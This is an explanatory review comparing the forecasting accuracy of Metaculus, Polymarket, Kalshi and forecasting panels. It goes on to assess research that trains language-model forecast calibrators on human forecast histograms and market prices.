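Direct comparisons of Metaculus and Polymarket have been too small to show which is more accurate. Larger tests of similar systems suggest that a good poll of forecasters and a heavily traded market are about equally accurate overall. Polls seem to be more accurate when an event is months away, and markets when news arrives quickly.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test compares forecasts of the same event under the same resolution rules. If one site counts any announced truce and the other requires a signed agreement, their forecasts can differ by many percentage points without either being wrong.

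The forecasts also have to come from the same time. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives an example from Kansas. On 26 October, Good Judgment's panel gave the Democrat Adam Hamilton a 52% chance, and Polymarket gave him 38%. By 2 November, the day before the election, Polymarket had moved to 53%, and Hamilton won. Comparing the panel's October forecast with the November price puts the market slightly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.22 against 0.23, but the market's price on 26 October scored 0.38. For the same reason, a test should use the price at a fixed time and not a time-averaged price, which includes information from after the forecast.

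A fair test also needs a score that rewards more than calibration, such as the Brier or log score.

Even then, luck matters more than skill in small samples. Suppose the right probability is always 50%, and one forecaster says 50% while another says 60%. The second forecaster's Brier score is 0.09 better when the event happens and 0.11 worse when it doesn't, so the average gap is only 0.01. It takes about 400 independent questions for a gap of that size to reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level. If the second forecaster says 55% instead, it takes about 1,500.

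### Different question lists

Average scores for whole platforms are easy to find but mostly reflect which questions each platform asks. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* counts how often Polymarket contracts resolved Yes, up to the end of 2025. The last column shows the Brier score a forecaster would get by giving that share as the forecast every time.

| Subject | Resolved contracts | Share that resolved Yes | Brier score from always forecasting that share |
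|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 14,389 | 30.7% | 0.213 |
| Sports | 31,636 | 35.3% | 0.228 |
| Crypto | 78,856 | 44.3% | 0.247 |

About 60% of these contracts resolved No. A platform that added political contracts and dropped crypto ones could improve its average score by up to 0.03 even if its forecasts got no better.

The distortion is larger when a platform splits one event into many contracts. If ten candidates run for an office, nine of their ten contracts must resolve No. Someone who knows nothing about the race and gives each candidate 10% gets a Brier score of 0.09, but would get 0.25 by answering 50% on a single question about which of two parties will win.

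wasabipesto, the developer of the tracking site *Calibration City*, avoided publishing overall Brier scores because some platforms automatically create dozens of contracts a day on whether a number will land in a given range, while others have far fewer questions, with longer lives and more uncertainty.

A skill score is one way to adjust for difficulty. It is the percentage by which a forecast's Brier score is lower than a benchmark's, so it depends on the benchmark. If 90% of the contracts on a list resolve No, always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 and always forecasting 10% scores 0.09. A platform that scores 0.08 on the same list has a skill of 68% against the first benchmark and 11% against the second.

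The forecasting company Hypermind reports a skill of 45.6% relative to chance across 1,141 markets over twelve years. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, concludes from such figures that Hypermind's markets are as accurate as those two exchanges. However, this is the company's own report, and similar average scores on different sets of questions are weak evidence of equal skill.

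### Metaculus against Polymarket on the same questions

The clearest matched comparison is from the American midterm elections of November 2022. firstsigma's *What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?* scored the forecasts that several platforms showed the day before the vote. Ten contests had forecasts from both Metaculus and Polymarket. The table shows the chance each platform gave the Republicans in the five closest contests, all of which the Democrats won, and each platform's average Brier score over all ten.

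| Contest | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the Senate | 60% | 46% | 66% |
| Pennsylvania, Senate | 51% | 42% | 58% |
| Nevada, Senate | 59% | 65% | 63% |
| Georgia, Senate | 51% | 63% | 64% |
| Arizona, Senate | 40% | 28% | 47% |
| Average Brier score, ten contests | 0.147 | 0.139 | 0.187 |

Both Metaculus forecasts were more accurate than Polymarket, as was the polling site FiveThirtyEight, which scored 0.153. But Polymarket gave the Republicans a higher chance than the Community Prediction did in all five contests, so the ten results are close to a single result. According to firstsigma, traders expected the polls to underestimate Republicans, as they had in the previous two elections, but this time the polls were accurate.

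To estimate how much this should change a reader's opinion, firstsigma used only the contest for control of the Senate. He started with equal confidence in every platform, then multiplied each one by the chance it gave the Democrats, divided by the platforms' average of 39%. This raises confidence in the Metaculus Prediction by 39%, lowers confidence in Polymarket by 13%, and raises confidence in the Community Prediction, which gave the Democrats 40%, by only about 3%. By firstsigma's rough estimate, it would take 10 to 50 similar results to establish a real difference between platforms, and FiveThirtyEight had covered only eight election cycles by then.

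Public trackers cover more questions, but their results are less definite. Brier.fyi, the successor to Calibration City, groups contracts and questions about the same event on Kalshi, Manifold (a market that uses play money), Metaculus and Polymarket. In a progress report on 931 linked markets, wasabipesto found no clear overall winner. Kalshi led by a few percent, Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus was best on science. Each event needs at least two linked markets, so the report covers at most 465 events, and the number on both Metaculus and Polymarket must be smaller.

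A stricter project, *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy*, matched 43 questions by their resolution rules and scored each pair of platforms only over the period when both had forecasts. Its progress report included no results because the team was still finding errors in the data.

Metaculus and Polymarket probably cover enough of the same questions for a larger test. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* counts 2,821 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket about risks such as military strikes, measles outbreaks and bank failures, which are close to Metaculus's usual subjects. Checking that the resolution rules match would take the most time.

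### How well calibrated are they?

Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues (PNAS, 2026) conducted the study of about a million resolved questions mentioned at the start. They pooled questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, sorted them into twelve subjects, and examined forecasts made from hours to years ahead. Events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, on each platform and in many subjects. The economist Tabarrok quotes the abstract in a blog post, *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), and comments, "Can't beat that." The study's earlier version, *The knowability of the future*, adds that forecasts are well calibrated early on, when information is still scarce.

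The pooled result mainly reflects markets. Metaculus had resolved about 9,200 questions by the end of 2025, so it could have supplied only around 1% of the million.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker objects that calibration is a weak standard, since forecasting 50% for every team in a sport without draws meets it perfectly. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, prefers the Brier score, which splits into three parts:

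Brier score = calibration error − separation + uncertainty

To calculate them, we group the forecasts by stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Separation is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is high when the forecasts sort events into likely and unlikely ones. Uncertainty is o(1−o), where o is the overall frequency, and depends only on the questions. Decker compares the 50% market with one that gives one side a 100% chance of winning in every game and is wrong 1% of the time.

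| Market | Calibration error | Separation | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% on every team | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% or 0%, wrong in 1% of games | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The second market is slightly worse calibrated but far more useful. Decker then compared markets with other available forecasts by Brier score. The markets consistently beat all of them except sports betting odds, which come from other markets. On geopolitics, they also beat ViEWS, Uppsala University's forecast of combat deaths.

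Good average calibration also hides errors in particular subjects. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measured these errors by finding the power to which the odds implied by a price must be raised to match how often events happened. A power of 1 means prices are right, and a higher power means they are too close to 50 cents. For political contracts on Kalshi with a week to a month left, the power was 1.83. At that power, a 70-cent price, which implies odds of 2.33 to 1, corresponds to odds of about 4.7 to 1, or a probability of roughly 83%.

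| Contracts | Power | Probability implied by a price of 70 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Politics on Kalshi, a week to a month before the end | 1.83 | 83% |
| Politics on Polymarket, average | 1.45 | 77% |
| Sports and crypto on Polymarket, average | 1.06 | 71% |
| Weather on Kalshi, last hour | 0.69 | 64% |

These conversions are approximate because they leave out a second adjustment for how often contracts in each group resolve Yes. The 353 million trades are also weaker evidence than that many independent trades would be, because many political contracts depend on the same few elections. Under cautious assumptions, about half of the variation in the powers is estimation noise. The finding that political prices are too close to 50 cents is the most robust, since it appears on both exchanges.

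### Polls of forecasters against markets

Few questions appear on both Metaculus and Polymarket, so the next best evidence comes from comparing similar systems. A bot once copied Metaculus questions to Manifold, and a Metaculus employee scored 64 of the yes/no questions over the time both versions were open. The Metaculus Community Prediction had an average Brier score of 0.084, against 0.107 for Manifold, and did better on 48 of the 64. The difference was statistically significant, but the questions came from Metaculus, many were about the war in Ukraine, and they had far more forecasters on Metaculus than traders on Manifold. Some of the Manifold markets probably had fewer than ten trades, so this is poor evidence about Polymarket's busier contracts.

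The best experiments come from the forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies funded between 2011 and 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, compared four groups on the same questions in its final season:

| | Prediction market | Prediction poll |
|---|---|---|
| Small, elite crowd | Superforecasters trade | Superforecasters state probabilities in teams |
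| Larger, ordinary crowd | Other forecasters trade | Other forecasters state probabilities in teams |

The elite groups, made up of the top 2% of forecasters from earlier seasons, clearly beat the ordinary groups in both markets and polls, even though the ordinary groups were about three times as large. The difference between markets and polls was much smaller and not statistically significant. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a review of the same research programme, adds that the best polls, combined with the best algorithms, were often at least as accurate as markets. Those algorithms gave more weight to forecasters with good records and extremised the result. The Community Prediction does neither, so its closest equivalent in the tournament is a simpler poll.

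Market design also affects accuracy. In a separate experiment with over 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions, Atanasov and colleagues compared an order book, the system Polymarket uses, with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. The automated market maker was more accurate, especially when few people were trading.

Outside geopolitics, *Predicting replicability* compared how well markets and surveys predicted whether 103 published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. If a forecast of 50% or more counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 75 findings (73%) and the surveys about 68 (66%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the test treated the two sets of forecasts as independent even though they were about the same findings.

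Good Judgment has tested its panel of superforecasters against Polymarket. The company sells the panel's forecasts, so it had a reason to publish favourable results. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* covers 25 interest-rate meetings of four central banks. Each forecast gave probabilities for a rise, a cut or no change.

| Test | Good Judgment | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Central banks, average over 1,756 daily forecasts | 0.135 | 0.159 |
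| Central banks, average over 25 meetings | 0.102 | 0.126 |
| 16 Senate races in 2026, if the Democrat won Alaska | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| The same races, if the Republican won Alaska | 0.108 | 0.130 |

The panel did better on 76% of the days before the central-bank meetings. But the 1,756 daily forecasts covered only 25 decisions, so the effective sample size is much closer to 25 than to 1,756.

The Senate test used forecasts from 2 November 2026. Alaska was still too close to call when Good Judgment published the results, so it gave a score for each possible outcome there. The other races show the same problem as in 2022. The panel gave the Democrat a higher chance than Polymarket did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio, Michigan and South Carolina, and the Democrat won all five. Iowa alone, where the panel gave the Democrat 52% and Polymarket 43%, accounts for about 40% of the gap between their scores if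 Alaska goes the way that favours Polymarket. A small national swing towards the Republicans could have reversed the ranking.

These tests are decent evidence that a selected panel can match or beat Polymarket. They are weaker evidence about Metaculus, where anyone can forecast.

### Markets against models and experts

In the 2024 presidential race, markets without a limit on each trader's stake were more accurate than poll-based models. Crane and Strumpf calculated daily scores, where lower is better, of 0.166 to 0.185 for these markets, 0.241 for Nate Silver's Silver Bulletin, and 0.252 for FiveThirtyEight and The Economist. A constant forecast of 57% to 59% for Trump would score about the same as the markets, and one of 50% about the same as the models. The markets' whole advantage therefore came from giving Trump, who won, a probability 7 to 9 points higher than the models did.

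Kalshi also beat FiveThirtyEight and The Economist across nineteen contested Senate races. It did worse than FiveThirtyEight on 24 House districts, scoring 0.241 to FiveThirtyEight's 0.192 (lower is better). The House contracts opened six days before the election and attracted less than $250,000 in total.

Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different test. They judged each model by the profit of a hypothetical trader who believed its forecasts and bet on them against the market. No model beat the market on the main presidential contract, but some beat it convincingly in less visible races.

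Markets did less well in the 2026 midterms. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) quotes a New York Times analysis that found markets did no better than election forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better near election day, when forecasts and polls were out of date. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, reports from the same analysis that his own model beat the markets at almost every horizon except the last few days.

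Polymarket has done badly at forecasting infectious diseases. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, examined 16 weekly markets on American flu hospitalisations. The markets ranked in the bottom quarter of the individual models that research groups submit to FluSight, the US government's forecasting hub. FluSight's combined forecast also beat them on every score. On measles, a standard statistical model that used only past case counts beat Polymarket in every month studied, with log scores about 34% better.

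The flu markets were about the cumulative hospitalisation rate, which can't fall, yet in the first one traders put 7.8% of the probability on values below the rate already reported. That share fell to about 1% within a few weeks but never reached zero. The markets attracted only $15,000 to $25,000 in a typical week, so traders could make little money by correcting such errors. The study covers only one flu season, and traders may improve.

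*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) covers five years of Kalshi's daily contracts on the next day's highest temperature in seven American cities. By the end of the first hour of trading, the markets' typical error was about 10% lower than that of the National Blend of Models, the best single public forecast. The markets beat it in six of the seven cities. This is the strongest evidence in favour of markets, because the same kind of event repeats every day and the test doesn't depend on one election.

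### When does each have an advantage?

Polls seem to be more accurate than markets over long horizons. In the intelligence tournament, order-book markets were less accurate than team polls when questions were months from resolution, and about as accurate in the last few weeks. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that a market due to resolve in a year carries essentially no information a few days after it opens. Manifold uses play money, so locked-up savings can't explain this result. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* also found that prices were further from the right probabilities at long horizons, because they were too close to 50 cents.

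niplav's *Range and Forecasting Accuracy* found that Metaculus forecasts, too, were less accurate further from resolution, both overall and within the same question. A Metaculus forecast made a year ahead is probably better than a thinly traded Polymarket price, but neither is likely to be very good.

Trading volume helps a market mainly by removing large errors. On Manifold, accuracy improved with volume up to 10,000 units of play money, with most of the gain coming from the first 1,000. Decker found that larger markets were not systematically more accurate. That comparison is hard to interpret because people bet more on interesting events, which may be harder or easier to predict.

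Decker used traders' luck to separate the effect of extra money from that of a market's predictability. When two people bet on opposite sides of a 50-cent contract, the winner gets a windfall and tends to spend part of it on the kinds of contracts they already trade. Some markets therefore receive extra money for reasons unrelated to how predictable they are. This money did not change prices or accuracy in the short run. Decker adds that the prospect of a larger market might still encourage traders to build better forecasting methods.

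A larger crowd isn't always more accurate. The tournament's elite groups beat crowds three times their size, but on Metaculus the best thirty forecasters never clearly beat everyone else. Good Judgment's researchers picked the top 2% using years of results on hundreds of questions, and these superforecasters worked in teams. Metaculus's open crowd probably does best on questions that attract many forecasters who return to update.

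Markets have the clearest advantage when information arrives every hour. Crosier found that, from one update to the next, the National Blend moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it, which suggests that traders had already used the information. The Community Prediction, by contrast, changes only after enough people update. Speed is little help without warning signs, though. Only 56% of the unscheduled geopolitical events that Fan and colleagues studied had a market probability of at least 50% a day ahead.

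### What does combining them gain?

For any single event, the Brier score of the average of two forecasts, p and q, is

average of the two Brier scores − (p − q)² / 4

The average of a Metaculus forecast and a Polymarket price has a Brier score at least as good as the mean of their two scores, but the gain is small when the forecast and price are close. If the forecast is 40% and the price is 50%, the gain is 0.0025. If they are 30% and 70%, it is 0.04.

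In the 2022 midterms, the average of the Community Prediction and the Polymarket price would have scored 0.166 over the ten contests, better than Polymarket's 0.187 but worse than the Community Prediction's 0.147. The two forecasts typically differed by about 6 percentage points, so their average would have scored less than 0.001 better than the midpoint of their separate scores.

Averaging the two forecasts beats the better source only if the gap between the sources' scores is smaller than half the average squared difference between their forecasts. If the forecasts always differ by 10 percentage points, the scores must be less than 0.005 apart. The main benefit of averaging is protection against choosing the worse source, since nobody knows in advance which one that will be.

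Adding a second source doesn't always improve a forecast. Dudley and Magdaleno looked for the mixture of Polymarket prices and FluSight's combined forecast that would have scored best on the 16 flu markets. They chose the weights after seeing the outcomes, which tends to overstate the weaker source's value, but the best weight on Polymarket was still zero under both the Brier and log scores. Under a third score, which accounts for how far the forecast was from the actual value, the best weight on Polymarket was 18%, but this only improved the score from 1.885 to 1.873.

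Averaging the two sources also does not remove an error they share. When people on Metaculus gave a 25% chance to an event that could happen at any time, it happened about 17% of the time. Raising the odds of a 25-cent political contract on Polymarket to the average power of 1.45 also gives about 17%. If both sites give a 25% chance that a government will fall by June, their average is also 25%, but the better estimate is probably below 20%.

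## What happens when both are used as one kind of training data?

Language models tend to be overconfident when they forecast. To train them to do better, human probabilities are a finer-grained target than the outcomes of resolved questions, which are only Yes or No. Dai and colleagues used both Metaculus forecasts and Polymarket prices to train a program that corrects other models' forecasts. They turned each question's forecasts or prices into a histogram and trained the program on all the histograms in the same way.

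### The calibrator and its data

The Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small language model with about a billion parameters. It takes a question and a larger model's forecast, such as 20%, and produces a curve over all possible probabilities, made of five Beta distributions. The mean of the curve is the corrected forecast, and its variance is supposed to measure uncertainty about the probability. The calibrator needs only the larger model's forecast, so it also works with commercial models whose internals are secret.

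The data consist of 11,355 resolved yes/no questions, 4,229 from Metaculus and 7,126 from Polymarket. The researchers left out weather, cryptocurrency and most sports questions, and split the rest by date. All the test questions resolved after the larger models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the answers.

| Questions resolved | Purpose | Metaculus | Polymarket | Polymarket's share |
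|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2025 | Training | 3,264 | 4,560 | 58% |
| April to July 2025 | Choosing settings | 545 | 1,372 | 72% |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Testing | 420 | 1,194 | 74% |

A Metaculus histogram shows how much forecasters disagreed, and a Polymarket histogram shows how much a contract's price moved between opening and close. Dai and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that both are informative about uncertainty. The calibrator's input doesn't include the platform's name, so it can learn a separate kind of spread for each platform only by picking up differences in how the questions are written.

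### Learning from outcomes and from histograms

The calibrator learns by reducing two penalties. The first is the negative log score of the curve's mean. If the mean is 60% and the event happens, the penalty is −ln(0.6), or 0.51. The width of the curve does not affect this penalty.

The second penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution matches another. Let h be the share of forecasts or prices in one histogram bin, and c the share of the curve's area in the same bin. The divergence is the sum of h × ln(h/c) over all bins. It is zero if the histogram and the curve match exactly, and very large if the curve has almost no area where the forecasts are.

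The table shows both penalties for three curves, using bins of one percentage point. The flat line gives every probability equal weight.

| Data | Beta(3,2) | Beta(30,20) | Flat line |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Every forecast is 60% | 4.1 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Half the forecasts are 40%, half are 80% | 3.6 | 6.6 | 3.9 |

The histograms of forecasts can distinguish the two Beta curves, but the outcome can't. Forecasts that are close together favour the narrow curve, and widely spread forecasts favour the wide one.

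Dai and colleagues ran an experiment with 30,000 invented questions and three groups with known curves. Adding simulated human forecasts brought all three learned curves much closer to the correct ones.

| Correct curve | Learned from outcomes alone | Learned from outcomes and simulated forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(50, 10), mean 83% | Beta(1.4, 0.4), mean 78% | Beta(44.8, 9.1), mean 83% |
| Beta(5, 5), mean 50% | Beta(0.6, 0.8), mean 43% | Beta(4.5, 5.0), mean 47% |
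| Beta(10, 50), mean 17% | Beta(0.2, 1.2), mean 14% | Beta(6.7, 33.5), mean 17% |

The simulated forecasts improved both the means and the widths, and the Brier score fell from 0.194 to 0.183. If the three groups were equally common, a forecaster who knew the correct curves would score about 0.176.

The means improved because a single outcome is a noisy estimate of the correct mean. In the first group, an outcome of 0 or 1 is typically 37 points from the correct mean, while one simulated forecast is typically 5 points from it. Real forecasts are less ideal than simulated ones, so they should help less.

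### How much did human data help?

The main results use forecasts from Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. AUC, the ranking score in the table, is the chance that a method gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Platt scaling is a standard correction that adjusts all forecasts using one formula with two fitted numbers.

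| Forecast | Brier score | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, uncorrected | 0.146 | 0.723 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.723 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes | 0.128 | 0.732 |
| Calibrator trained on outcomes and human data | 0.125 | 0.742 |
| Mean human forecast | 0.061 | 0.958 |

Most of the improvement comes from correcting overconfidence. About 83% of the test questions resolved No, so forecasting 17% every time would have scored 0.141, better than Claude's uncorrected forecasts. Platt scaling also achieves most of the improvement. Human data lowered the score by a further 0.003.

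Human data produced this small gain with all seven larger models that Dai and colleagues tried, improving the Brier score by 0.001 to 0.003 and also improving the ranking score. But all seven comparisons used the same test questions, and scores typically varied by 0.001 to 0.005 between training runs. A calibrator trained on the histograms alone did about as well as one trained on both histograms and outcomes (0.125 against 0.126 in a separate set of runs), so the two signals seem largely interchangeable.

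The curves fit the human histograms poorly. For Claude, adding human data reduced the average divergence from 9.0 to 8.8. With 100 bins, a flat line has a divergence of at most ln(100), or 4.6. Unless the researchers used a different scale, the trained curves fit worse than a flat line would. This may be because many curves are narrow and in the wrong place, which the divergence penalises heavily, as the 6.6 in the earlier table shows.

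The human baseline of 0.061 also makes the remaining gap look larger than it is, because it probably includes Polymarket prices set after important news, whereas Claude worked from what it had learned in training. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) measured how much a late price can distort such a comparison, using 208 questions from the play-money market Manifold. The average forecast of 15 language models had a Brier score 2.72 times that of the final market price. Using the price on 1 August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, lowered the ratio to 2.01.

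This implies that the market's score was about 0.132 at the earlier date and 0.098 at the end. About three quarters of the questions had already resolved by August, so the difference comes from the remaining quarter, where later information improved the market's score by roughly 0.14. The market still beat the models at the earlier date, so hindsight probably explains only part of the gap between humans and Claude.

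### Questions from Kalshi

Dai and colleagues also tested the calibrator on 3,208 questions from Kalshi, more than half of them about finance. They chose events with a trading volume above 10,000 and picked one contract at random when an event had several.

| Larger model | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.238 | 0.251 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.235 |

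Platt scaling did not improve the forecasts here, so what the calibrator learned transfers better to a new platform. The forecasts are still weak, since always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers published no Kalshi results for a calibrator trained on outcomes alone, so it is unclear whether the human histograms contributed to the improvement.

### Does a wide curve predict a larger error?

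Dai and colleagues sorted the test questions by the variance of the calibrator's curve and found that Brier scores got steadily worse as the variance rose. They conclude that the variance is a reliable signal of forecasting error. The larger models' own statements of confidence were a much poorer guide.

However, like the spread of human forecasts, the variance tends to be larger near 50%, where errors are larger anyway. Even if α+β were 5 for every question, so that the calibrator assigned equal confidence to all its probabilities, the variance would be 0.042 at a mean of 50% and only 0.008 at a mean of 5%. The researchers would therefore have to show that the variance predicts error better than m(1−m) does, where m is the mean.

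### Sparse and distorted human data

To see how much human data the calibrator needs, Dai and colleagues discarded part of each question's data before training. With Claude's forecasts, the Brier score was 0.127 with no human data, 0.129 with 10% of the data, 0.127 with 25%, 0.128 with 50% and 0.126 with all of it. The ranking score rose from 0.729 with no human data to 0.738 with 10%. They interpret the results as robustness, but the similar Brier scores also fit the simpler explanation that human data makes little difference.

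Discarding data also affects the two sources differently. Removing 90 of 100 Metaculus forecasters takes 90 opinions out of the histogram, but removing 90 of 100 prices from a Polymarket history usually leaves much the same path.

The second test distorted the human data in several ways.

| Change to the human data used in training | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.126 |
| Replace 25% of forecasts with random numbers | 0.131 |
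| Replace 50% of forecasts with random numbers | 0.144 |
| Halve every forecast's distance from 50% | 0.157 |
| Increase every forecast's distance from 50% by half | 0.125 |
| Lower every forecast by 10 points | 0.125 |
| Raise every forecast by 10 points | 0.137 |

Pulling forecasts towards 50% did the most damage and made the calibrator's forecasts worse than Claude's uncorrected ones. Two of the distortions did no harm, because they moved most forecasts towards zero and most events didn't happen.

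Real Polymarket prices have a milder version of the most damaging distortion. About 63% of the Polymarket questions are about politics. The average correction in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* implies that a 70-cent price on a political question is only about three quarters as far from 50 cents as it should be. Averaging prices up to the close pushes them the other way, because prices move towards 0 or 100 cents as the outcome becomes clear. The net effect on the training data is unknown.

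### Do both histograms carry the same signal?

Dai and colleagues did not split their results by platform, so the overall results can't show whether disagreement among Metaculus forecasters and movement in Polymarket prices are useful in the same way. Since Polymarket supplies 74% of the test questions, human data could have helped on Polymarket and had no effect, or even a harmful one, on Metaculus.

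The two histograms can have similar widths for unrelated reasons. In the earlier examples, the standard deviation was 18 points for a crowd that disagreed around 30% and about 19 cents for a price that opened at 30 cents and moved steadily with the news. A calibrator trained on contracts about jury verdicts would treat the spikes in their histograms as a sign that traders were sure of the odds, when the traders had only received no news.

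Price movement is less of a problem for the mean of the curve. A rational price has no drift, so over many similar questions, later prices average out to the price on the day of the forecast. Later news therefore makes a single question's target noisier but doesn't bias it. The curve's width, however, reflects how far the price moved after that day.

The paper also gives no date for the Metaculus histograms, saying only that they came directly from Metaculus's API. If they show the forecasts just before each question closed, many would be spikes near 0% or 100%, because by then the outcome was nearly known. If they date from soon after each question opened, they would show much more disagreement and contain much less information.

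Some histograms also rest on very little data. A Metaculus question needed only one forecast to be included, and a single forecast always produces a spike. A Polymarket question needed five recorded prices for training, 30 for choosing settings and 100 for testing. The researchers raised the threshold to keep the number of recent questions manageable. If the prices were twelve hours apart, five would cover two days and 100 about seven weeks. The calibrator may therefore have learned what spread is typical partly from contracts whose prices barely had time to move.

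Five experiments could separate the signals:

| Experiment | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Report the test results for each platform separately | Whether human data helps on both |
| Train on the histograms of one platform and test on both | Whether what the calibrator learns from one kind of spread transfers to the other |
| For the same Metaculus questions, train once on the forecast histogram and once on the Community Prediction's history | Whether disagreement and movement have different effects when the questions are identical |
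| Keep each histogram's mean but swap the widths of questions with similar means | Whether the width adds anything to the mean |
| Use only prices from before the larger model's forecast | How much of the benefit comes from later news |

The third experiment is the cleanest because it changes only the kind of spread. The fourth is probably the most informative about the gain of 0.003, which might come entirely from the means. A probability such as 85% is a softer target than a plain Yes, so it would discourage overconfidence even if its histogram had no meaningful width.

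Scoring the platforms separately would need more test questions. If the forecasts from two versions of the calibrator typically differ by 5 percentage points, the gap between their Brier scores on 420 questions has a standard error of about 0.002, so a gain of 0.003 on Metaculus could easily be luck.

### Treating the price as the true probability

Levy's Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2025, online June 2026), used Polymarket prices without a histogram. Levy took the 512 contracts with the most trading and treated the current price of each as the event's true probability. For each contract, a language model read the question and a short news summary, then wrote 16 answers. Training made the answers closest to the price more likely.

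The reward was the answer's expected log score if the price were the true probability. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from −1.66 to −0.42 (higher is better). The larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62 on the same questions without this training. When Levy gave the models longer summaries, Claude improved much more than the trained models did.

The best possible reward, for an answer that exactly matches the price, is −0.69 if the price is 50 cents and −0.33 if it is 10 cents. All the trained models, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, levelled off at rewards between about −0.48 and −0.30. Levy attributes this to the limited information in the summaries, but the models may also have been approaching the best reward those prices allow.

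A more serious limitation is that prices were both the training target and the test. A model that reproduced the market's errors exactly would get the highest score, so the results show that the trained models agree with the market more than Claude does, but not which model predicts events better. The test questions were also the last 128 that the model saw in training, not questions from a later period. In October 2026 Levy added that eight of the 1,024 summaries had contained the current price or something close to it, which is too few to explain the result.

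The argument for training on prices rather than outcomes is based on a separate experiment with school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One version rewarded the model for getting close to the correct answer. In another, Levy treated the answer as a probability and replaced it with 0 or 100 at random, so an answer of 60 became 100 in 60% of cases. A third version rewarded only the correct format. After 512 examples, the model got about 75% of answers right in the first version, 65% in the second and 67.5% in the third, so training on random outcomes worked no better than rewarding format alone.

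Levy now thinks this result is weaker than it looked, because later research showed that the training method makes models overconfident when outcomes are random. The number of examples matters too. Dai and colleagues used 7,824 training questions and a different method, and training on outcomes alone improved Claude's score from 0.146 to 0.128.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains why the choice between prices and outcomes as a training target should depend on the amount of data. Suppose that many similar events each have a 30% chance. A single outcome is typically 46 percentage points away from 30%. If a price is typically 8 points away, it is as informative as about 33 outcomes. But if every price is too high by the same 8 points, averaging more prices doesn't help, while the average of several hundred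 outcomes would be much closer to 30%. Prices are therefore the better target when similar events are rare, and outcomes are better when they are common. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a choice between variance and bias.

Lee and colleagues also note that training a model only on prices makes it hard to beat the market. They recommend training on both prices and outcomes, with less weight on prices from markets with few participants. One earlier system counted an answer as correct if it lay between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60 cents and the event happened, any answer from 60% to 75% counted as correct.
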